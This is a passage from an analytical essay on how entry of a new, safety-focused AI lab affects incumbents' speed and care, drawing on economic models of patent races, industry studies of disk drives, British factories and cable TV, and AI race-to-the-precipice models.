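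In Igami and Uetake's 2016 draft, a firm's incentive to innovate rises steeply as the number of firms grows from one to three. After three or four, extra rivals make no consistent difference. A monopolist has little reason to replace its own product, while a firm with one or two rivals has to innovate before they do.

Once a market has three firms, the effect of further rivals on a firm's investment depends on its prospects. The most productive firms keep investing more as rivals are added, though each extra rival matters less. Middling firms invest about the same amount, and weak firms often give up as the market gets more crowded. Extra rivals also raise investment in the early years, when firms can expect a long stream of profits, but often lower it in the later years, when leaving the market becomes a realistic prospect. AI companies expect their market to grow enormously, so the early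 years are probably the better comparison. If so, a fourth or fifth strong rival would still lead the others to invest a little more.

The plateau is also in each firm's effort, while the industry's pace depends on the combined effort of all firms. A fourth firm that doesn't push its rivals to work harder still adds its own work, as in the race model.

But much of that added work may be duplication or catching up. Igami and Uetake's 2019 slides compare simulations in which the government blocks mergers at different points. The table shows three of these policies.

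| Merger policy | Average number of firms | Total innovations | Average position of the best technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all mergers, even to monopoly | 5.80 | 45.45 | 13.62 |
| Block mergers once three firms remain | 6.24 | 48.79 | 13.73 |
| Block mergers once six firms remain | 6.46 | 50.48 | 13.75 |

The number of innovations is 11% higher under the strictest policy than under the loosest, and the number of firms rises by about as much. But the industry's best technology ends up only about an eighth of a step higher, most likely because most of the extra innovations bring weaker firms closer to the leader. For anyone worried about dangerous capabilities, the level of the best technology matters more than the number of innovations.

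The storage capacity of disks was doubling roughly every year, and in their 2016 draft Igami and Uetake assume that this trend continues at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. Their curve shows only how often a firm upgrades its equipment to keep up with the trend and lower its costs. The model does not cover whether more disk makers would have made the trend itself faster, and the equivalent question is the main one for AI.

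### Counting the frontier labs

Placing AI on these curves requires counting the labs, and the count depends on how close to the frontier a lab has to be. A narrow count includes only companies with a serious claim to having the best general models. A wide count adds other companies with large research programs or large models. Both counts require judgment, especially for 2015, when there was no common test of general ability.

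| Date | Narrow count before a newcomer | Wide count before a newcomer | What the newcomer would be on the narrow count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, before OpenAI | 1 (Google, including DeepMind) | 4 (adding Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu) | The second firm, on the steep part of the disk curve |
| 2021, before Anthropic | 2 (Google and OpenAI) | 5 (adding the same three) | The third firm, still on the steep part |
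| Late 2026 | 3 (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) | At least 8 (adding Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek) | The fourth firm, where the plateau begins |

If we count competitors narrowly, OpenAI and Anthropic each entered when the field had so few firms that, according to the hard-disk study, a new rival matters most. One more lab today would matter much less. With a broader count, the field already had enough firms in 2015 that neither company's arrival should have made the others work much harder.

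The narrow count seems better for 2015, at least for judging what the founders believed, because Altman's email named only Google as the company to beat. The choice is less clear for 2021, because a lab that trains good models but trails the leaders may still worry them if it has enough money to catch up.

By late 2026 the leaders were very close. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on an Epoch AI index that combines many tests, beating the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, November 2026). The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gap was equal to roughly four months of progress. Within days OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which about tied with Anthropic's model (Epoch AI, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). Google was not far off either. Its Gemini 4 Carbon, then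 open only to selected users, had led a different ranking in late October (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026).

These are the level firms in the inverted-U model, which predicts that more competition makes each of them push harder. But a new lab would start behind them as a laggard, and the model predicts that strong competition discourages laggards because catching up would earn them so little. That prediction assumes the laggard wants profit. A safety-focused entrant that wants to be at the frontier to gain influence, and has backers who share that aim, may keep going where an ordinary company would give up.

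It is hard to say which side of the inverted U's peak the AI industry is on, because the British scale is based on profit margins. That works for established manufacturers, but a lab that spends more on research than it earns in sales has a negative margin, so it would score above 1, the score for perfect competition. Such a lab may charge customers far more than it costs to serve them and still lose money because it is investing heavily in future models.

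These studies also fit OpenAI's first years poorly, because all of them concern firms that compete for customers, and in 2015 OpenAI had nothing to sell. It couldn't take sales from Google or force Google's prices down, so any effect it had on Google's pace in those years came through other channels, such as competition for researchers or fear of losing a future market. For that period, the race models are a better guide than the product-market curves. Anthropic held back its first model for a time, so it too joined the research race well before it competed for customers.

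Like the race model, these curves reflect only how many firms there are, how close together they are and how much profit they make, not a newcomer's aims. They also can't show whether firms became more careful. In the British data, a patent on a safety device counts as much as one on a faster engine if later patents cite both equally often.

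## When do established firms speed up because of a new rival?

Counting the firms in an industry doesn't show how an incumbent reacts to a particular newcomer. For example, comparing Intel with and without AMD leaves out what Intel did when it expected AMD to enter the market.

An established firm has a reason to innovate before a new rival can, because it has profits to protect. But it also has a reason to wait, since a new product would take sales from its existing one. Economists have argued for decades about which reason is stronger. Studies of British factories, disk drives and cable television suggest that the answer depends largely on how good the rival is.

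### What a monopolist will pay to keep a rival out

In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery gave the standard account of preemption, which means innovating early to keep a rival out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a monopolist earns 100 and a new technology would let an outsider into its market. If the outsider gets the technology, the two firms compete and earn 35 each, so the outsider will pay up to 35 for it. The monopolist keeps its 100 if it gets the technology first and earns 35 otherwise, so it will pay up to 65.

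The monopolist can outbid the outsider because competition lowers total profit. Two competing firms earn only 70 between them, less than the monopolist earns alone, so the monopolist would lose more from the outsider's entry than the outsider would gain. The monopolist would buy the technology even if it had no plans to use it.

*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of the field, lists the conditions for this result. The firm that spends the most on research must be nearly certain to win, and its patent must keep everyone else out. There must be no other way into the market, and the incumbent must start as a monopolist.

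AI meets these conditions poorly. A lab that trains a better model doesn't stop others from training one as good, and in late 2026 the leading labs were only months apart. So preemption makes sense only if being first brings a lasting advantage, such as customers who don't switch, or if a lab believes the first very powerful system will determine who holds power afterwards. OpenAI's founders believed this when they worried about an AGI dictatorship.

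Preemption also weakens when there are several incumbents. Suppose three firms earn 25 each, and a fourth would cut that to 16. Keeping the newcomer out is worth 9 to each incumbent, while getting in is worth 16 to the newcomer. The three would lose 27 between them, so they would outbid the newcomer if they could share the cost, but each would prefer one of the others to pay. Gilbert reports a related result by the economist John Vickers, who found that the newcomer has more reason to bid than any incumbent when there are many incumbents and the improvement at stake is small.

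The monopolist might also buy the patent from the entrant. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that the original result assumes nobody can sell the patent afterwards. If the entrant won and then sold its patent to the monopolist, the market would still yield 100 instead of 70. The two firms could split the extra 30 evenly, leaving each with 50. Winning the patent is then worth 50 to each firm, so the firm that can do the research more cheaply wins.

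A large AI company can make this kind of deal by buying a newcomer, as Google did with DeepMind in 2014. If the founders refuse on principle to sell, the large company loses that option and has more reason to race them.

### Why an incumbent may hold back

Kenneth Arrow made the opposite argument in 1962. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 from its old product, and a new product would earn 150 but make the old one worthless. The monopolist would gain only 50 by introducing the new product, while an outsider with no existing product would gain the full 150.

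Arrow's monopolist, however, keeps its profit of 100 if it does nothing, because nobody else can innovate. Once an outsider might introduce the new product, the monopolist could lose everything by doing nothing, and introducing the product first is worth 150 to it, the same as to the outsider. Cannibalization discourages an incumbent only to the extent that it expects to keep its old profits if it waits.

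Arrow was writing about cheaper ways to make an existing product, and Gilbert's survey draws no general conclusion about new products. In *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, Moresi and Schwartz (2023) find that a secure monopolist may have more reason than a competitor to add a product that is merely different, but never more reason to add a better one. New AI models mostly aim to be better than the old ones, so Arrow's argument probably applies to a lab that feels safe from rivals.

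Most incumbents are neither completely safe nor certain to lose their market, and Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, modeled incumbents in this position. As in the standard race, spending more improves a firm's chances but doesn't guarantee that it wins. The incumbent has less reason than the entrant to end the race, because its old product keeps earning money until somebody wins. If the new product makes the old one worthless, the incumbent therefore spends less than the entrant.

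This result doesn't hold for every kind of innovation. Gilbert notes that if the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, one can easily construct examples in which the incumbent invests more than twice as much as the entrant.

The next table shows three cases under the same assumptions as the earlier race examples with running costs. In all three, the incumbent's old product is worth 100. In the bottom two rows, the new product is no better than the old one, so the incumbent would want it only to keep the entrant out. If the entrant wins in either of those rows, each firm ends up with 35.

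| New product | Incumbent's hazard rate with no rival | Incumbent's rate facing an entrant | Entrant's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 150, makes the old one worthless | 3.1% | 7.2% | 8.8% |
| No better than the old one | 0% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| No better, and research costs a tenth as much | 0% | 27.5% | 21.1% |

An incumbent outspends the entrant on research when research is cheap, because the entrant could succeed soon. If research is expensive, the entrant will probably take decades to succeed, so the incumbent does little research and collects its profits.

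Someone founding a safety-focused company needs to know whether the incumbent will go faster than it would have gone alone. Most of the debate among economists is about a different question, whether incumbents innovate more than entrants. In the top row, the incumbent is slower than the entrant, as Reinganum found, but it is more than twice as fast as it would be alone. A slow incumbent is therefore not evidence that the entrant had no effect on it.

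### When a leader can ignore a newcomer

The race models discussed so far leave out experience, so no firm can be ahead. In some other models, a firm is sure to make the discovery once it has done enough research in total. If the leader can always respond in time to keep its lead, followers have no chance of winning and give up. Gilbert concludes that additional entrants to such a race should not affect the leader's pace if they start far enough behind.

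The leader loses this security once success depends partly on luck. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower competes only if it has some chance of overtaking the leader, which uncertain research can provide. Gilbert also describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a leader relies on what it already knows and eases off, while the follower works harder to catch up. In those simulations, a firm may spend more or less as its rival learns more, depending on how much experience helps.

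AI looks more like the uncertain kind of race, because researchers take ideas with them when they change employers and a company with enough money can buy the chips it needs. Even so, few leading firms would worry about a lab with small models and little funding. How close a newcomer has to be before an incumbent reacts is an empirical question.

### New foreign factories in Britain

Aghion, Blundell and colleagues, several of whom had earlier worked on the inverted U, studied how British factories responded when foreign firms opened plants in their industries (*The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity*, 2009). They expected the response to depend on an industry's distance to the frontier, meaning how far it lay behind the best technology in use.

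Suppose a firm earns 100 and could earn 120 by innovating, so innovating is worth 20 to it. Now suppose a foreign firm with the best technology has a 50% chance of entering, and if it enters, it will take the whole market from any firm with worse technology.

- A firm near the frontier can survive if it innovates. It then earns 120 for certain, compared with an average of 50 if it doesn't, so innovation is now worth 70.
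- A firm far behind loses to the entrant either way. Innovation raises its average earnings only from 50 to 60, so it is now worth 10.

To test this, Aghion and colleagues followed 5,161 British establishments in 180 industries from 1987 to 1993. They measured entry as the share of an industry's workers employed at new sites opened by foreign firms new to that industry in Britain. They measured distance to the frontier by comparing output per worker in each British industry with that of the same industry in the United States. About a fifth of their observations came from industries level with their American counterparts or less than 3.5% behind, and another fifth came from industries at least 50% behind.

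Foreign firms may avoid building in industries whose existing firms are about to improve, in which case a simple comparison would understate how much entry spurs incumbents. To address this, Aghion and colleagues again used policy reforms, such as the European single market, which opened some industries to newcomers more than others. This method gave larger estimated effects near the frontier, which is consistent with foreign firms having avoided strong incumbents.

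They then estimated the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in foreign entry, equal to 0.5 percentage points of an industry's employment. It raised incumbents' later growth in output per worker by 2 percentage points a year in industries near the frontier (the 10th percentile of distance). It raised growth by 0.7 points at the median and lowered it by 0.6 points in industries far behind (the 90th percentile). These effects are large, since growth averaged only about 1% a year. The fitted equation implies that entry begins to reduce incumbents' growth once the American industry is roughly 40 to 50% more productive than theirs.

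Productivity can rise without innovation, for example when a firm copies a newcomer or closes its worst plants, so Aghion and colleagues also counted the American patents of 174 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange. Patents followed the same pattern as productivity. In the fitted equation, half a point more foreign entry went with about 29% more patents in an industry on par with its American counterpart, though the margin of error is wide. In industries far behind, it went with fewer patents.

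Another possibility is that incumbents learned from the foreign firms. But firms far behind have the most to learn, and they gained the least. Learning could still explain this if only advanced firms know enough to absorb a newcomer's methods. Aghion and colleagues reply that, apart from the effect of entry, industries further behind were growing faster, which would be surprising if they were bad at learning. AI companies may well learn from a newcomer too, but the reason an incumbent sped up makes little difference to the pace of the race.

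New British-owned firms had no detectable effect on incumbents' productivity or patents. Aghion and colleagues think most of these firms entered behind the technological frontier. Their theory predicts that entry one step behind the frontier has little effect on the most advanced industries, and that entry two or more steps behind has no effect on any industry.

Size is another possible explanation. The average British newcomer's plant was about a tenth as big as a foreign newcomer's in the same industry. An incumbent may ignore a small firm even if the small firm has excellent technology, and it is hard to separate the effects of size and technology in the data. A new AI lab that is small is usually also behind in technology, since building frontier models takes a lot of money.

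The study also shows how British factories reacted, but the frontier was mostly in the United States, so much of the extra growth could have been catching up with methods already in use there. In AI, the incumbents that matter most set the frontier, and if they speed up, the best available capability improves faster too.

### Disk makers that waited too long

Preemption and cannibalization can affect the same firm, and researchers can measure both in the disk drive industry. Each generation of drives used smaller disks than the last. Only about half of the established firms ever switched to the next generation, and those that did were about two years later than the newcomers.

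In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) studied the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. He estimated how readily customers would swap one size for the other and how much it cost firms to switch. He then simulated the industry with each incentive removed in turn. The table gives the results from his 2013 draft. The gap is the share of newcomers that had adopted the new drives minus the share of incumbents that had, averaged over the early years.

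| Simulation | Gap between newcomers and incumbents |
|---|---|
| The industry as estimated | 10.3 points |
| No cannibalization: each incumbent runs its old and new drives as separate businesses | 5.3 points |
| No preemption: firms ignore their own effect on rivals | 16.5 points |
| Incumbents lose their cost advantage | 51.7 points |

Incumbents were slower than newcomers to switch to new drives because the new drives would have reduced sales of their old ones. Removing this cannibalization closes about half of the gap, and in the published version, Igami attributes at least 57% of the gap to it. Incumbents could make the switch more cheaply than newcomers, so they weren't slow because they were bad at innovating.

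Preemption also had a strong effect, since the incumbents would have lagged 59% further behind without it. These disk makers were therefore slower than the newcomers but faster than they would have been with no rivals to worry about, as in the top row of the Reinganum example. Igami's simulation removes the fear of both newcomers and other incumbents, so it doesn't show how much newcomers alone sped the incumbents up.

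In the draft's estimates, an incumbent's chance of switching to the new drives in a given year rose to 37% in 1988, just before demand took off, and then fell to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making the new drives, and it was no longer profitable for another to join them. A wave of entry can thus make incumbents rush while switching is still profitable, and then lead the remaining ones to give up. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 may have been a similar rush.

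How an established AI firm reacts to a new rival should depend on how much existing business it has to protect. Google earns most of its money from search advertising, and a chatbot that answers questions directly might reduce that income. This gave Google a reason to delay releasing one, but the reason would have weakened once another company was about to release one anyway. A lab that sells only access to its models has little existing business to protect, so a new rival would not speed it up in this way.

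Igami's study, like the later one on disk-drive mergers, takes technical progress as given. Its results are about how soon firms adopted a drive that everyone expected, which is closer to launching a chatbot than to inventing the model behind it.

### Cable companies and city hall

The foreign manufacturers and disk makers were ordinary businesses. The closest evidence on entrants with other aims comes from American cable television, where some cities with their own electric utilities could also build a cable system. A city answers to its residents, so it may care more about good service and low prices than about profit.

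In *Fighting City Hall*, a study of more than 3,000 cable systems, Seamans (2012) found that private cable companies upgraded faster where the city might start its own cable system. They also upgraded faster when the possible rival was a city than when it was another private company. The upgrade let networks carry signals in both directions instead of one, and it cost the industry billions of dollars between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s. In a working paper, *Entry Deterrence and New Technology Deployment in Cable Tv Markets*, Seamans estimated that companies upgraded 20% faster on average where the city owned an electric utility.

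The effect disappeared when a state passed a law restricting cities' ability to build and run cable systems. This is good evidence that the companies were upgrading in response to the threat of entry, rather than because cities with their own utilities differ from others in some other way.

It is harder to tell why the established firms worried more about cities than about private entrants. Seamans points to the different objectives of cities and private firms. A private entrant stays away if it expects too little profit, whereas a city might enter an unprofitable market because its residents were getting poor service. An upgrade removes that reason to enter. But a city with an electric utility also has poles, repair crews and a monthly bill going to every household, which would make it a formidable competitor whatever its aims. A law that keeps the city out can't show whether its aims or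 its assets caused the worry, because it removes the threat from both.

Seamans's earlier work on prices makes an entrant's aims seem less important. Seamans (2008) found some evidence that cable companies used prices to deter cities with utilities, and also telephone companies, which certainly sought profit. They did not seem to use prices to deter other cable companies. Perhaps they were alarmed by large organizations from outside the industry that had their own connections to customers.

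If aims do matter, the cable case suggests that incumbents could discourage a safety-focused founder by becoming more careful. A founder who enters because incumbents are careless would then have less reason to enter. But Altman's 2015 email objected to Google getting there first, and Google could not have answered that objection by hiring more safety researchers.

Companies that upgraded when a city threatened to compete with them were also slower to sell the new services that the upgrade made possible. They apparently built the capacity to keep the city out, before they had much commercial use for it. An AI company could likewise respond to a newcomer by training stronger models and keeping them in-house. Release dates would then change little even though development had sped up.

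### What to expect from a new AI lab

If AI companies behave like these firms, incumbents should react strongly to a safety-focused lab only once its models come close to the best available. The date of its first competitive model should therefore matter more than its founding date.

This prediction is complicated because incumbents may react to how advanced they expect a rival to be. Cable companies reacted to cities that had not yet laid any cable, presumably because a city could have bought modern equipment and offered a modern service from the start. A lab with famous researchers and ample money might likewise provoke a reaction before it has trained anything. A response by Google to OpenAI in 2015 or 2016 would therefore also fit the pattern if Google's managers expected OpenAI to reach the frontier soon. This makes the prediction easy to confirm after the fact. A stricter test is whether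 incumbents ignore a lab with modest funds and models well behind the best. If they speed up anyway, the British pattern doesn't carry over to AI.

The reaction should also vary among rivals. The British results suggest that the leaders would speed up while companies far behind slowed down or left. An average over the whole industry might then show no effect, even though the most dangerous capabilities were arriving sooner.

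An entrant's focus on safety probably doesn't weaken its rivals' reaction. A company loses the same customers however careful the new lab is, and the cable companies reacted more strongly to the entrant with aims other than profit. But founders have some control over how close to the frontier they come, and when. *Disruptive Timing* models an entrant choosing when to introduce a new technology, and finds that the right timing can delay or prevent the incumbent's response. Anthropic's delay in releasing the first Claude may have postponed a reaction. Now that its models are among the best available, its rivals will probably react.

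## Does more competition make developers less careful?

The models and industry studies so far are mostly about speed. Care takes time and staff, so a developer in a close race may give up some care to finish first. An extra competitor could therefore make the technology more dangerous even if it barely changed the arrival date.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race in which teams gain speed by giving up safety:

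1. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e measures the teams' hostility to each other. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters. If µ is 2, the best possible team's lead over the worst is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

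In the simplest version, teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose µ = 2 and e = 1, and a team that had planned on total safety considers lowering its safety level by one percentage point.

- Its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point, however many rivals it has.
- Its AI becomes one point more likely to cause a disaster, but this matters only if the team wins. With two teams, that happens half the time, so the cost is half a point. With three teams, the cost is a third of a point.

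With two teams, the benefit of lowering safety equals the cost, so both teams stay at total safety. With three teams, the benefit is larger, so all of them lower their safety. Winning with a less safe AI is worth less, so the benefit shrinks as safety falls, until it equals the cost at a safety level of s = 2/3. Adding the third team therefore raises the chance of disaster from zero to one in three. In general, each of n teams chooses s = µ/(en), or total safety if that exceeds 1.

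In the other two versions, teams have more information. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its margin over the second team, Δ. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, or total safety if Δ/e is more than 1. At that level, the second team would rather lose than take the risks needed to overtake.

The table gives the chance of disaster when µ = 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

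| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Three teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Three teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 50% | 19% | 25% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 23% | 32% |

A third team usually makes disaster more likely, and so does more hostility between teams. But an extra team can reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. For example, when the importance of capability (µ) is 4 and hostility (e) is 0.5, a third team lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 3.1%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of three teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

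More surprisingly, teams that know more about each other are more dangerous in this table. This result may depend on each team making only one choice. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance over time. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to hold back, because a firm that can't see what its rival is doing has less reason to trust that the rival is holding back too. Frontier labs release models that anyone can test but keep their newest ones private, so neither result clearly applies to them.

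Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that adding firms increases the danger, but for a different reason. In their model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts some resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. The model fits a company that splits off from another, as Anthropic did, better than one that brings new money into the field.

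### A newcomer that is always careful

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team will give up safety when doing so is to its advantage. The payoffs in their model can also be used to work out what happens if one team refuses.

Suppose all capabilities are public, and a newcomer that always chooses total safety faces one rival. If the newcomer is ahead by L, the rival can still win by setting its safety just below 1 − L, which gives it a payoff of about 1 − L. If it lets the newcomer win, it gets 1 − e. The result depends on the newcomer's lead:

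- If the newcomer is behind, the rival wins with total safety, as it would have done alone.
- If the newcomer is ahead by less than e, the rival cuts its safety and overtakes, and the chance of disaster is L.
- If the newcomer is ahead by e or more, it wins and there is no disaster.

If hostility between the newcomer and its rivals, e, is 1, the newcomer needs a lead as large as the advantage of dropping every precaution. If e is 0.25, it needs only a quarter of that, so a newcomer that its rivals trust can win with a much smaller lead. In these terms, OpenAI's 2018 pledge to assist a safety-conscious project that was close to success was a promise to keep hostility low.

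A leader that refuses to compromise on safety can make disaster more likely. Suppose e = 1 and the careful team leads by 0.8. If it insists on total safety, its rival wins with a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If it is willing to lower its safety level to 0.8, it wins, and the chance is 20%. With a lead of only 0.3, refusing to compromise is safer. The careful team would have to lower its safety level to 0.3 to win, for a 70% chance of disaster, while if it refused, its rival would win with a safety level of 0.7, for a 30% chance.

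A newcomer to AI is more likely to face several incumbents that are already racing each other. In the next table, e = 1 and one of two incumbents leads the other by 0.4.

| Newcomer's position relative to the better incumbent | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | Better incumbent | 0.4 | 60% |
| Behind, or ahead by less than 0.6 | Better incumbent | 0.4 | 60% |
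| Ahead by 0.8 | Better incumbent | 0.2 | 80% |
| Ahead by 1 or more | Newcomer | 1 | 0% |

The incumbents have already given up so much safety that a perfectly careful newcomer affects them only if it is far ahead. If its capability is random like everyone else's, with µ = 2, it wins one race in 24. In this example, the chance of disaster averaged over all possible capabilities is 42%, the same as with the two incumbents alone, because the races that the newcomer makes more dangerous exactly offset the ones it wins. An ordinary third team would have raised the chance to 53%.

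Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful, finding that "cautious public entry" can improve welfare in some environments. But a private lab may find it harder to stay as cautious, because it has to keep attracting investors, while a government-run entrant can count on public money.

### How carelessness spreads

Developers also adjust their behavior to what works for others. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this as a race of many rounds in which developers tend to copy whoever earns more. A safe developer pays an extra cost and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer moves at a faster speed, v, but if it is always unsafe, it has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings.

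When the final prize is much larger than the income along the way and p is above 1 − 1/v, developers earn more if all of them are safe than if all of them are unsafe. But safe behavior spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v). With v = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe behavior spreads even though every developer would earn more if all of them were safe.

The 78% figure assumes that a developer is equally likely to meet a safe rival or an unsafe one. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, averaging a quarter. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, averaging three quarters, and it finishes 1.5 times as fast. A safe developer therefore earns more only if a setback would wipe out the unsafe developer's earnings more than 78% of the time.

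A third developer makes this worse. If a developer is equally likely to have zero, one or two unsafe rivals, the upper threshold rises to 88% by the same calculation, while the lower one stays at 33%. Han and colleagues also find that adding developers mainly changes the upper threshold.

Safe developers do much better when the final prize is far away and most income comes from products sold along the way. Han and colleagues find that in a long race with low risks, developers can be more careful than is good for them. But they measure welfare by the developers' average earnings. If a disaster also hurt people outside the race, more care would be worthwhile.

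The later paper *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) tests something close to Anthropic's race to the top. It puts the same game on networks in which developers compete only with their neighbors and copy the more successful ones. When the researchers made the best-connected developers always act safely, even when this put them at a disadvantage, many others became safe too. In long races, converting a single developer, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make everyone safe.

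This is weaker support for a safety-focused lab than it seems. A well-connected developer takes part in many races at once, and its neighbors compare its total earnings with their own, so it can look successful even if it does poorly in each race. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided earnings by the number of neighbors, uneven networks behaved much like even ones. The few frontier labs all compete with each other, so none has more competitors than the others. Cimpeanu and colleagues also converted existing developers rather than adding new ones, so their result supports persuading an incumbent to be careful at least as much as founding a competitor.

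### What people did in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar game online for money. They recruited 471 participants, and 340 finished. Each participant ran a company in a race against one other company. In every round, a safe move took the company 1 step forward, while an unsafe move took it 1.5 steps and earned more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

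The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2. But the more often it had been unsafe, the more likely it was to suffer a setback and lose all its earnings. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a nine-round race, two players who were always safe would earn 59 units each. Two who were always unsafe could expect about 61 units each at the lowest risk level, but only 27 at the middle level and 7 at the highest. An unsafe move is still tempting because just one is enough to beat a player who is always safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that move adds less than 7 percentage points of risk.

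| Factor | Relation to unsafe play |
|---|---|
| Maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90% | 64%, 56% and 56% of moves were unsafe |
| Willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task | No clear relation |
| Rival's last move was unsafe | Odds of an unsafe move 1.8 to 2.4 times as high |
| One step further behind, after both had played safe | Odds about 1.3 times as high |

The results supported neither of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players were no safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and their attitude to gambling didn't predict their choices. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, were less safe on average, but the difference isn't statistically significant in the analysis that accounts for paired players influencing each other.

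The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weak. The researchers looked for the effect only after their main predictions had failed. The effect appears mainly when both players have just been safe, and it is barely significant (p = 0.048) or not significant (p = 0.113), depending on whether the analysis includes each player's first move. In simpler analyses, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe.

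The evidence that players responded to their rivals is better, but it isn't conclusive. In an analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless from the start, an unsafe move by the rival raises a player's odds of moving unsafely by only about a third, and the result just misses statistical significance. If the effect is real, it is both good and bad for a safety-focused entrant, because players who copy a rival's unsafe moves also play more safely when the rival does.

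Every race in the experiment had two players, so the results can't show what effect a third would have. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, but its players are language models.

### Rushed work in biology

Better evidence on competition itself comes from biologists who work out the shapes of proteins and often race to publish first. A public archive, the Protein Data Bank, scores the technical quality of each result. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 newly solved proteins. They used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how often other papers would cite the result, then compared promising projects (at the 90th percentile of predicted citations) with unpromising ones (at the 10th).

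About 6% of unpromising projects ended up in a race, and promising ones were 3.8 percentage points more likely to. Scientists also finished promising projects about two and a half months sooner, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The same scientist did lower-quality work on more promising projects, so the difference wasn't just because careless scientists chose them.

Promising proteins might also be harder to solve, which could explain the lower quality. Adjusting for protein size made little difference. As a better test, Hill and Stein compared other scientists with some publicly funded groups whose job was to map as many kinds of protein as possible, and who cared less about publishing first. Only 19% of these groups' results had an associated paper, compared with 83% for other scientists. The groups' work was also lower in quality for more promising proteins, but the decline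 was less steep. From the difference, Hill and Stein estimate that competition made scientists finish the promising projects about four months sooner and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

These groups are the study's closest equivalent to a safety-focused entrant, and their example suggests that an organization with a different aim can resist some of the pressure. But they mostly avoided the pressure by working on less popular proteins, and only 3% of their projects were in races, compared with 8% for others. A frontier lab can't avoid competition in the same way. The study doesn't show whether the presence of these groups made other scientists more careful.

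Projects that actually ended up in a race were finished sooner, but their quality was no lower, which fits less well with the idea that competition makes scientists less careful. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the fear of a rival, and that recorded races are a poor measure of that fear.

In a survey experiment, 309 structural biologists were asked to imagine a project. Those told that a rival was probably working on it too expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those told that a rival was unlikely. They also planned slightly fewer quality checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six. The drops were 5% to 10% for repeating key experiments and running extra ones. Scientists in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers. If these answers are honest, competition reduces the time people spend much more than the number of checks they plan.

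Later work made up most of the lost quality, though Hill and Stein estimate that redoing rushed structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. If a rushed AI system caused a catastrophe, there might be no chance to redo the work.

### When buyers, courts and regulators reward care

Competition can also reward care if customers want reliable products. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that competition doesn't always reduce safety, since factors such as liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Armstrong and colleagues' model has no customers, courts or regulators, so developers' only reward for care is avoiding a disaster.

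The models by Han and colleagues and by Cimpeanu and colleagues include buyers to some extent. An unsafe developer may be found out, and then it earns nothing from its product that round. In their standard example, safe developers pay a cost of 1 per round and the two companies share product revenue of 4. Being safe earns more in every round if unsafe products are found out more than 58% of the time, even with no risk of disaster.

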